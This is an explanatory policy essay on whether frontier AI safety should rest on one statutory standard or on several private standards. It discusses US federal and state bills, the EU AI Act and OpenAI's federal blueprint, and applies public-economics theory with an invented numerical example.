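# Single statutory standards versus multiple private standards for frontier AI

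## What a frontier AI standard is, and which parts can be single or several

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, although each law that regulates these companies defines the term differently. A standard for frontier AI consists of a safety requirement and a way to check whether a developer has met it. A statutory standard is set by a legislature, or by an agency under a statute, and binds every developer the statute covers. A private standard comes from a body outside government, such as an industry association. Developers may follow it voluntarily, and sometimes a law gives it force.

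Large developers already write their own rules in safety frameworks, which are published documents on how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The usual reason for wanting further rules is external harm, meaning harm to people other than the developer and its customers. A developer has a commercial reason to fix a model that gives bad tax advice, because customers can take their money elsewhere. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have dealt with the developer, so its prices and contracts give it no reason to take account of them.

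People who accept all this still disagree about whether there should be one standard or many. This is four questions, because a standard has four parts and there can be one or several of each.

### The four parts

Take a plain duty: a developer must keep its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

The coverage threshold is the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a developer or a model falls under the rule. Laws measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. With a single threshold, the whole duty applies to every developer above it and to none below. With several, the duty increases by tier. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has three tiers. Any company that has trained a large enough model would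 have to publish a report when it releases one, while only the developers with the highest revenue and spending would have to pay an outside organisation to judge whether their precautions suffice.

The required outcome is the level of safety that a developer must reach, by whatever method. Allowing no help at all is not a usable standard, because even a biology textbook helps a would-be poisoner a little. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's help with a biological weapon only if the help is not publicly available and there is a foreseeable and material risk that it will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer in the top tier has done enough when the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This single formula allows different levels of danger. If two models were equally useful to a weapon-builder,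 the one with larger expected benefits could pass while the other failed. A legislature that wanted a single level would have to cap the risk regardless of benefits. There are several required outcomes when each developer picks the risk thresholds in its own safety framework and the law only holds the developer to what it wrote.

The method is the set of tests, benchmarks and procedures an examiner uses to judge whether the developer has reached the outcome. For example, an examiner could ask the model a fixed list of virology questions, or compare how far novices get in a laboratory with and without the model's help, which takes much longer and costs more. A government could prescribe one test for everyone. The FRONTIER Act would instead have each would-be examiner submit a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies. A Commerce Department official could grant a licence only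 after finding every element of the plan adequate.

The last part is the verifier, who runs the tests and reads the results. This can be the developer, a public agency or an outside firm. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the European Commission has the power to evaluate models itself. The American proposals rely more on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess developers' safety measures. There can be as many IVOs as apply and qualify.

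Whether one part is single or several doesn't determine whether the others are. In Britain, thousands of private garages carry out the annual roadworthiness test on cars, but all follow one official manual, so there are many verifiers and one method. A medicines agency is a single verifier that accepts several methods. It judges every drug, but accepts trials of quite different design for a vaccine and for a cancer treatment. Since each of the four parts can be single or several, there are sixteen possible arrangements. Strictly, "a single standard" describes only the one in which all four parts are single, but people use the phrase for many of the others.

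In practice, the parts affect each other. Suppose two verifiers hold the same licence and apply the same required outcome, but one uses the list of virology questions and the other uses the trial with novices. A model that refuses every question on the list might still help a patient novice who asks in small steps, so it would pass with the first verifier and fail with the second. A developer free to choose between them would in effect face two required outcomes, even though the statute set one. Several methods can therefore produce several levels of safety unless somebody checks the methods against each other.

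### Audits and legal protection

A third-party audit is an examination of a developer by someone independent of it. The FRONTIER Act contains two kinds. Developers in the middle and top tiers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Those in the top tier would also retain an IVO to assess whether the framework, and the precautions under it, were good enough. In the biological-weapon case, the yearly auditor would confirm that the company ran the tests it promised to run, and the IVO would assess whether those tests would catch a dangerous model. A company with a weak framework could pass every yearly audit without deceiving the auditor, as long as the framework met the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write.

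California's legislature faced the same ambiguity. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, the state's bill on IVOs, defined an audit as either a check on whether a system complies with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". In both cases the auditor needs something to audit against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best where there is a defined set of expectations. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made a similar point at a debate, saying that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Despite their different perspectives, they agree that someone still has to decide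 on the outcome when verifiers are hired.

Governments can also give a private standard legal effect without requiring anyone to follow it. A safe harbour protects a developer from legal liability if it meets a stated standard. If the victims of an attack sued, a developer with the right certificate could use it in its defence. The 2025 version of SB 813 tied certification by private bodies to protection of roughly this kind, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The FRONTIER Act would instead give immunity to the verifier, with no matching protection for developers. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

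### The dispute over state laws is a different dispute

In Washington, "one standard" usually means one national rule in place of fifty state rules. The legal tool is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Preemption can set a ceiling, which bars states from adding any rules of their own in the field, or a floor, which displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force.

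The industry's case for a national rule rests on the cost of complying with many laws at once. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the adoption figures are CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore weak evidence, though the concern behind it is less weak. Schruers pointed to online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

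On the other side of the debate that Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy", where lawmakers can try different rules that Congress could then copy. His bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office. The White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

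Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a theory that some state AI laws are already preempted because they conflict with federal regulation. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC, a privacy group, denies that the president or the commission has the power to preempt state law.

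The House proposals have changed a good deal in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. The July bill has no time limit, but it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the federal rules in these areas from a ceiling into a floor, so states could set stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of the month. One difficulty with a floor is that someone has to decide whether a given state law is stricter than the federal one or only different.

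Whether public officials or private bodies write the tests and judge the results is a separate question from which government makes the rule, and the answers can be combined freely. Utah's bill was a state rule with a public office receiving reports. California's SB 813 is a state law about private verifiers. The EU has one rule for all its member countries and a public enforcer for the largest models. The FRONTIER Act would create one national rule with several private verifiers, and its sponsors present the two as compatible. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, promises a "uniform national standard" and independent assessments in the same paragraph. "Uniform" there means uniform across states, so a person who wants one national rulebook could still favor either one agency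 or several licensed firms to test whether a model would help someone build weapons.

The disputes overlap on one issue, auditing. The July bill's preemption clause covers it, so a national scheme of private verification would displace state audit requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of preemption. SB 813 would probably not be preempted, because its scheme is voluntary and places no obligation on developers.

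### The law in December 2026 and the three positions

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It lapses in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it, and the speakers in the debate that Keith covered doubted that a comprehensive law would follow within a year. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. SB 813, which its governor signed on 9 September, sets up a voluntary system of IVOs from 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. New York and Illinois have similar frontier laws, but only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Illinois's governor had yet to sign its law when the firm wrote in June, but Trahan's office was listing it among state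 statutes by July. Virginia has only ordered a study of IVOs. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. This summer's amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment software, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

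There are three positions on what should come next. Supporters of a single statutory standard want government to set the required outcome and the method for every covered developer, and to be accountable for checking compliance. Supporters of several private standards want competing bodies outside government to write the standards and developers to choose among them, with the law offering at most a safe harbour. The nonprofit Fathom and other supporters of one public goal with several licensed verifiers want government to set the required outcome and leave the methods and the judging to private bodies whose licences it can grant and revoke. In the fullest version of this approach, called a regulatory market, developers must buy oversight from competing private regulators.

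## The economics of uniform public provision and varied private provision

The choice among these three positions is a case of an older question in economics, which is when a government should provide one version of something for everybody and when people should be able to get different versions. Economists have mostly asked this about towns, schools and armies. Some of the conditions in their theories hold for frontier AI, but others fail badly.

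### What people have to share

In a market, a person can buy brown shoes even if most people prefer black. By contrast, Friedman (1962) pointed out in *Capitalism and Freedom* that two neighbours can't have different amounts of national defence, so they have to argue, vote and then live with the same result. He called such matters indivisible and accepted that politics must settle them. But he wanted few of them, because he thought each additional matter requiring agreement puts more strain on a society, especially where people hold strong and opposing views.

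Friedman also saw a possible role for government where there are "neighborhood effects", his term for external harms and benefits, such as the pollution of a stream. But he was wary of this argument, because officials find these effects as hard to measure as anyone else does and because he thought people had stretched the idea to defend nearly any intervention.

A government can demand strict precautions from one frontier AI developer and lighter ones from another, but the risk to the public is indivisible. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a person who would have paid for stricter testing is as likely to fall ill as one who thought testing a waste of money. On Friedman's own reasoning, a country therefore needs a single political answer to how much risk of catastrophe it will accept. It can still let developers stay within that limit in different ways, just as a country with one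 level of defence can buy its ships and aircraft from several firms.

Friedman's positive case for variety was that it allows experiments. He granted that uniform standards for housing or sanitation could improve conditions in many places, and perhaps on average, but he thought they would prevent the experiments that can bring even tomorrow's laggards above today's average. That concern carries some weight for tests for dangerous capabilities, because nobody has settled on a best method. It carries much less for how much danger a company may create, because a failed experiment there can kill people who never agreed to take part.

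### People who want more than the majority does

Weisbrod (1972), in *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, examined what happens to outvoted people when a vote sets one level of a public service for everyone. If seven voters each pay the same tax per unit of the service, majority rule gives the middle voter the amount he or she wants. Three others pay for more than they want, and three get less than they want.

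The three who want more can move elsewhere, form a smaller government of their own, buy a private substitute or set up a voluntary organisation. The three who want less can do little except move or lobby. A single statutory standard for AI would leave people in much the same position. A developer or customer who wants more safety than the law demands can pay for additional testing, while a developer who finds the law too strict can only lobby for a change or take its business to another country.

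Weisbrod expected private bodies to act first, before a majority wants any public provision. As fragmentary evidence, he cited sixteenth-century England, where philanthropists paid for schools, hospitals and fire-fighting equipment that people now expect government to provide. Frontier AI has followed the same order so far, since developers published safety frameworks before California required them.

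Weisbrod's theory gives private standards a narrower role than their advocates usually want. In it, voluntary organisations add to what the government provides but cannot exempt taxpayers from the public minimum. His theory therefore supports private standards that are stricter than the statutory one, but not ones that replace it.

He also noticed that private substitutes tend to differ in kind from the public service. A shipowner who lacks a lighthouse can install radar, which helps only his own ship. Somebody who bears the whole cost will choose the form that benefits him most, with little regard for others. A bank that buys assurance about an AI model would presumably pay to learn whether the model leaks account data, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model helps with pathogens.

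None of this requires public employees to do the testing. Weisbrod counted a service as government provision whenever the government paid for it, even if a private firm supplied it under contract. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government Nonprofit Cooperation*, criticised theories that explain nonprofits by the failures of markets and governments, arguing that these theories obscure how naturally private bodies and the state work together. Combining a public goal with licensed private verifiers is one such arrangement, although for-profit verifiers may behave differently from the nonprofits Salamon and Toepler had in mind.

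### Choosing a provider by moving

The economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave argued that no market could determine the right amount of a public good, because people have a reason to understate how much they want it, hoping that others will pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this need not be true of local services. Towns offer different combinations of taxes, schools, parks and police, and families reveal what they want by moving to the town that suits them.

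If developers choose among private standards as families choose among towns in Tiebout's model, competition among standards might match each developer with a suitable one. Tiebout's result depends on seven assumptions, however, and only some of them hold for developers.

| Tiebout's assumption | Developers choosing among private standards |
|---|---|
| Residents can move freely | Roughly holds. A developer can change verifier without moving its offices, though it must give new people access to its models. |
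| Residents know how the towns differ | Holds for developers, which have staff to study the tests. The public knows far less. |
| There are many towns | Fails for now. California's system of IVOs starts only in January, and there is no federal one. |
| Jobs do not tie residents to a place | Roughly holds. A developer's staff and customers don't tie it to one verifier. |
| One town's services do not affect other towns | Fails for catastrophic harm. |
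| Each town has a best size | Plausible. A verifier has a limited number of skilled examiners. |
| Towns below that size try to attract residents | Plausible, and a danger. A verifier short of clients could attract them with an easier test. |

Tiebout's fifth assumption, that one community's public services do not affect other communities, matters most. A family that picks a town with low taxes and poor schools sends its own children to those schools, but a developer that picks a lax standard saves money and time while strangers bear most of the additional risk. Tiebout recognised that towns also affect each other. A town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour neglects law enforcement. Where such effects are large enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated", and he gave the state police and the FBI as examples.

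In a footnote he contrasted defence with radio broadcasting. A keen listener may be willing to pay more than a neighbour who rarely listens, but someone who wants a strong army is not content for the neighbour to pay less, and thinks the neighbour ought to want one too. Catastrophic risk from AI is closer to defence, because a person who worries about epidemics is little reassured by one careful developer if another will release a similar model without precautions.

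### The decentralization theorem

In 1972, Wallace Oates stated the case for local variety as a theorem, which Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues quote in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*. If central provision saves no money and what one place provides does not affect other places, then giving each place the efficient level of provision for its own circumstances leaves people at least as well off as giving all places any single level, and usually better off.

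Stated this way, the theorem is hard to dispute, because providing the best level in each place can't be worse than providing the same level everywhere. Its practical value is in the conditions it requires. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues note that Oates also assumed a benevolent government, one that tries to maximise its people's welfare. For frontier AI, the corresponding assumption would be that whoever picks each developer's standard wants the level that is best for society, but a developer picking its own standard has other aims.

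The theorem also assumes that a central government will treat everyone alike. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, expected this because a central agency finds it hard to learn what each place needs, and because voters would press for equal treatment even if it knew. He applied the framework to regulation as well as spending.

The pressure for equal treatment looks weaker in AI policy, since the FRONTIER Act has three tiers and its sponsors seem comfortable with them. The knowledge problem is harder to dismiss, because a developer knows more than any agency about what its unreleased models can do. In Oates's theory, though, the local government also has a reason to use its knowledge for the residents. A frontier developer lacks the same reason to protect outsiders, so letting it decide solves the knowledge problem but creates an incentive problem.

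The condition about cost is also doubtful. Wallis and Oates (1988), in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, observed that some services, such as zoos and museums, need a large initial expenditure before they are useful. A small town may not have enough people to justify it. Designing a laboratory trial to measure how much a model helps with biology, and training examiners to run it, is probably similar. The design would cost about the same for five developers as for fifty, and only a handful of frontier companies could share the cost.

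Spillovers between districts weaken the case for local provision, but they don't always make central provision better. Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, showed that a rise in spillovers can narrow the gap between central and local provision, contrary to the usual prediction. In a model by Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues, local provision remains better despite spillovers when voters elect local governments and national party leaders have power over who stands for local office. Those leaders want votes everywhere, so they have a reason to restrain a local politician whose policies hurt a neighbouring district. The researchers found support for this result in data on education and health from 135 countries over 30 years.

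If the government licensed private verifiers, its power to withdraw a licence would play a role like that of the party leaders. Verifiers could use their own methods but would have a reason to consider people who aren't their clients. However, schools and clinics are very different from AI models, and a verifier may fear losing a large client more than losing its licence.

### What a club can and can't provide

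Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) analyzes goods that a group can share while keeping other people out. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains the theory with the example of a swimming pool. The members have to decide how big the pool should be and how many people to admit, and each decision depends on the other.

Developers who share a verifier's laboratory, staff and tests must decide how large a facility to fund and how many members should share it, as in Buchanan's theory of clubs. More members can share the cost of more thorough tests, but eventually the examiners have too much work and developers have to wait for permission to release their models. At that point, a second verifier makes sense even if it applies the same standard as the first. Buchanan's theory therefore gives a good reason for having several verifiers even if all developers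 want the same level of safety.

Club theory is a poor guide to how much testing a standard should require. Marciano (2021), in *Retrospectives*, explains that Buchanan designed clubs so that each person could pay exactly what he wanted. Buchanan meant to do without a social welfare function, a formula for judging an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing. This is attractive if the members are the people affected. A club of AI developers can withhold its certificate from companies that don't pay, but it can't exclude outsiders from the benefits of preventing an epidemic. The people with the most at stake don't belong to the club, so its members could agree unanimously on a level of testing that is much too low for everybody else.

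### The cost of a poor fit

These theories imply a trade-off, which a small model can make exact. Let s_i be the strictness of precautions that would be best for society for developer i, and let s be the strictness that a rule requires. The mismatch cost is the loss from holding the developer to a rule stricter or laxer than s_i. It can be modeled simply as k(s − s_i)², where k converts the squared gap into money. Because the gap is squared, missing by two points costs four times as much as missing by one.

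There is a plausible reason for the squared term. Suppose that precautions of strictness s cost ks², so each further step costs more than the last. Suppose also that each unit of strictness prevents harm worth 2ks_i, which is larger for a more dangerous model. The net benefit, 2ks_i·s − ks², is then greatest at s = s_i, and at any other strictness it is lower by k(s − s_i)².

If all developers must meet one standard, the total loss is lowest when the standard equals the mean of their best levels. The loss is then k times the sum of squared deviations from that mean. Wallis and Oates likewise say that uniformity causes little loss if the best levels vary little. Having several standards reduces the loss because each can be set at the mean for a smaller, more similar group of developers. But every standard also has a fixed cost, F, for writing it, training people to apply it and supervising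 them.

In an invented example, five developers have socially best levels of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and k is $1 million. A single standard set at the mean, 5.4, is too strict for the developers at 2, 3 and 5 and too lax for those at 8 and 9, and the total loss is $37.2 million. If the government instead writes two standards, 3.33 for the first three developers and 8.5 for the other two, the loss falls to about $5.2 million. The second standard saves about $32 million, so it is worth having if F is below that figure.

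A third standard would save much less. With the developers at 2 and 3 in one group, the one at 5 alone and those at 8 and 9 together, the loss would fall by about $4.2 million to $1 million, so F would have to be very low to justify the third standard. A small industry also has less to gain from variety than a large one with equal differences among its members. If there were ten developers with the same spread of best levels, the second standard would save $64 million, while F might hardly change.

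The formula treats a rule that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which understates the harm of laxity where the result could be a catastrophe. If each squared point of laxity were weighted four times as heavily as a squared point of excess strictness, the best single standard would rise from 5.4 to about 7.1. The developers at 2 and 3 would then have a stronger objection to a uniform standard, and the public would have more to fear from a dangerous developer in the lax group.

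### When developers choose for themselves

Now suppose that each developer, rather than the government, chooses which standard it follows. A company weighs the cost of precautions against the share of the harm that it would bear itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation. If it bears half the harm, its preferred strictness under the net benefit formula is half the socially best level. The five developers therefore prefer levels of 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 4.5. These are all closer to the lax standard (3.33) than to the strict one (8.5), so all five choose the lax standard. The losses, in millions of dollars before any fixed cost, are as follows.

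| Socially best level | One standard at 5.4 | Government assigns 3.33 or 8.5 | Developers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.56 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 5.76 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 8 | 6.76 | 0.25 | 21.78 |
| 9 | 12.96 | 0.25 | 32.11 |
| **Total** | **37.20** | **5.17** | **58.56** |

Letting developers choose among standards costs $21 million more than requiring a single standard, and the two most dangerous developers cause nearly all the damage. The government has also paid for a strict standard that no developer uses.

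The $58.6 million loss assumes that developers do exactly what the standard requires. If 3.33 were only a minimum, the developers at 8 and 9 would voluntarily choose 4 and 4.5, and the loss would be about $40.9 million. That is only about $4 million more than the loss under one standard. It is also only slightly less than the loss with no rule, which would be about $45.8 million if every developer followed its own preference.

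The result also depends on how much of the harm a developer bears. At a share of about 66%, the developer at 9 would choose the strict standard, and letting developers choose would already work better than a single rule. At about 74%, the developer at 8 would choose it too, and all five would be under the standards the government would have assigned them. Shares that high are plausible for a fault that mainly hurts paying customers but implausible for an epidemic, where the damages could exceed everything the company owns. The argument for letting developers choose among standards is therefore reasonable for ordinary product quality but weak for catastrophic risk.

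Evidence on competition among governments is more hopeful. During the Reagan administration, the federal government gave states some of its environmental powers, and critics feared that states would relax their rules to attract business. Oates reports that, in the handful of studies of this period, neither spending on pollution control nor environmental quality fell. If anything, the studies found some signs of a race to the top. He still thought the wider literature was inconclusive about races to the bottom. The comparison with AI is also loose. A state's voters breathe much of the pollution that their state allows, so a state bears more of the harm from a lax rule than a developer does. Whether private verifiers attract clients by being lenient needs separate evidence.

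Oates's knowledge problem also weakens assignment by the government. If officials in the example mistook the most dangerous developer, at 9, for a low-risk company and gave it the lax standard, the total loss would be $37 million, erasing nearly all the gain from having two standards. The opposite error, putting the developer at 5 under the strict standard, would add only about $9.5 million. An agency that is unsure about a company should therefore lean towards the stricter group.

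The government could instead let developers choose and reward those that pick the strict standard. In the example, the reward would have to be worth between about $20 million and $35 million to each company. Below that range, the developer at 8 would stay with the lax standard, and above it, the developer at 5 would switch to a standard much too strict for it. A safe harbour could serve as the reward, provided that the strict certificate gave more protection than the lax one.

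Whether several levels of strictness do better than one therefore depends on who assigns developers to them. A statute with two tiers could place the same five developers at 3.33 and 8.5 and save the same $32 million without private bodies, as long as its coverage thresholds put each company in the right tier. Supporters of private standards need another reason to prefer private authors, such as better knowledge of the technology or a willingness to try new tests.

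### One required outcome and several methods

That further reason is easier to find for methods than for outcomes. Strictness in the example refers to precautions, and a more dangerous model needs more of them to reduce risk to the same level. The five developers' different best levels therefore don't mean that the public should accept more danger from some of them. A government could set one acceptable level of risk, as Friedman's argument about indivisible matters suggests, and still expect very different precautions from the developers at 2 and 9.

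Different methods can then compete on how well and how cheaply they show that a developer has reached the outcome. Developers will still prefer the easier test, but the damage is small if the tests are almost equally strict. Suppose that the developers at 8 and 9 must meet the strict standard of 8.5 and may choose between two tests. One works as intended, while the other passes a developer that has reached only 7.5. Both developers choose the easier test, and their combined loss rises from $0.5 million to $2.5 million. That is a modest price if having two tests helps examiners discover what each one misses.

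The cost grows quickly with the gap, so someone with authority over both verifiers has to compare the tests, for example by running both on the same model. If the easier test let through a developer that had reached only 3.5, the strict standard would not be met in practice, and the two companies would lose a combined $50.5 million.

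## The case for one statutory standard

Supporters of a single statutory standard have several reasons for wanting government to set both the required outcome and the method. One is that developers could not pick the easier test if the law allowed only one.

### Why the law should decide

A catastrophe could harm people who have no say in a developer's safety framework, so supporters conclude that how much of that risk to accept is a public decision. In Britain, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), wrote that such decisions must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said much the same in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. OpenAI, which the rules would bind, agrees. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, begins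 from the principle that democratic governments must set the rules.

When testers disagree about a model's risks, a statute could give the final decision to someone who doesn't profit from its release. Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, finds that a new model gives real help with a pathogen, but the developer's own team finds that it doesn't. AISI has no power over the developer, which cooperates voluntarily, so the developer's opinion prevails by default. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when public and company assessments differ.

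Supporters also argue that a common rule protects careful developers from careless ones. Suppose two companies have similar models ready, and thorough testing takes three months. If only one company does the testing, the other has three months to sign up customers who may never switch. Each might be willing to wait if it knew the other would. A law can make them both wait, but a voluntary standard can't, because the careless company need not join. If companies must choose among private standards, the careless one can still pick a standard that takes three weeks over one that takes three months. The protection comes from equal strictness, though, so a government could also provide it by holding several verifiers to one required outcome, as long as it kept their tests equally strict.

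Such a law levels the playing field only among competitors it can bind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Chinese developers increasingly release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The EU partly addresses this problem by applying its rules to any provider that offers a model in its market, wherever the provider is based. The level-playing-field argument is therefore stronger for an American or European rule than for a British one.

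A single standard, with one test and one reporting format, would also let people compare the safety of different developers' models. If one developer reports that its model answered 40% of a set of virology questions, and another reports that its model gave novices no significant help in a laboratory, a newspaper reader can't tell which model is safer, and neither can an insurer setting a premium or a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

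A duty to publish doesn't by itself let the public compare companies' reports. Khan (2026) critiqued OpenAI's proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She pointed out that the company would write the framework and the report and choose which passages to withhold. She thinks a law would have to specify what each report contains, how often it is due, where the company files it and who settles disputes over withheld passages. The regulator would also receive a complete confidential copy.

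Qualified testers are also scarce. Suppose a country has 60 of them, and a full assessment takes a team of 20 with skills in biology, computer security and model behaviour. One agency could field three teams, but none of four rival verifiers with 15 people each could field even one. Governments can assemble staff on this scale. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026).

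The U.S. government certifies private assessors to examine cloud-computing services because there are too many services for officials to handle. Khan argued that with about five frontier developers, government assessment could be quicker to set up and more independent, since a developer wouldn't be paying its own examiner. She accepted that the work could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, which might justify a mix of public and private assessors.

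Finally, voters can remove legislators but not the board of a private certifier. They seem to care about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll after November's congressional elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, the same voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so much of the concern may be about electricity and land. Elections are also a poor way to correct technical faults in a standard, such as a badly designed virology test.

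Accountability to Parliament hasn't yet produced a British law either. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but Rijo (2026) noted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that it had introduced no bill more than two years later. The two-month deadline for answering MPs and peers has since passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

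### What the existing statutes fix and leave open

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this position. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that they could cause serious harm across the Union. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much or which tests a provider should run.

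A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of this. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to examine four risks in particular: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It also writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it would accept, and reports to the Commission on each model. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission assesses whether it has. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared, so it had to take this second route.

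The EU therefore has one public body that judges compliance and one official method for complying, though developers can use other methods. Signatories still propose their own limits on risk, so the required outcome isn't fully uniform, but the Commission can challenge a limit it finds too loose.

California's attorney general has no comparable power to judge whether a company's limit is safe enough. SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the company decides what to say about each. These subjects include how the company defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of critical safety incidents, usually within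 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 is thus a single statute that contains several private standards, one for each large developer. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that doubles novices' success rate in a laboratory, and another promises "appropriate safeguards" whenever its managers consider the risk high. If both release such a model, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A precise promise exposes a company to penalties that a vague one avoids, so the law gives developers a reason to promise little. Publishing the frameworks is supposed to counteract this, but it will work only if customers, journalists or investors read them and object to the vague ones.

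New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. It shortens the usual incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit by an independent third party. An auditor who checks only compliance could catch the first company in the example breaking its promise, but would find little fault with the second.

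OpenAI treats the three state laws as an emerging consensus that also fits international approaches. But Khan replied that the state laws, the EU code and the industry's voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, and that combining them would be a substantial drafting job.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for what it calls "reverse federalism". States would try out frontier safety laws first, and Congress would then adopt the common elements nationwide and preempt state laws on the same risks. The federal law would require companies to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI opposes blanket safe harbours, so a company that complied could still be liable for severe harm.

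The blueprint would also expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI wants a national rule mainly because the gravest risks cross state borders. It adds that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. A single rule would also give developers "regulatory certainty", which is in OpenAI's commercial interest.

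The blueprint would rely on one legislature and common auditing standards, but it would not create a single statutory standard, because each developer would still write its own safety framework and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Private assessors certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments. OpenAI says it prefers "multiple sources of expertise" to one institutional gatekeeper.

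Khan worried most that preemption would come first and SB 53 would lose its force before the federal system could work. Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but the methods and institutions meant to replace them will take years to build. But OpenAI writes that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", so the warning applies mainly to a Congress that adopts the easy parts of the plan and postpones the rest.

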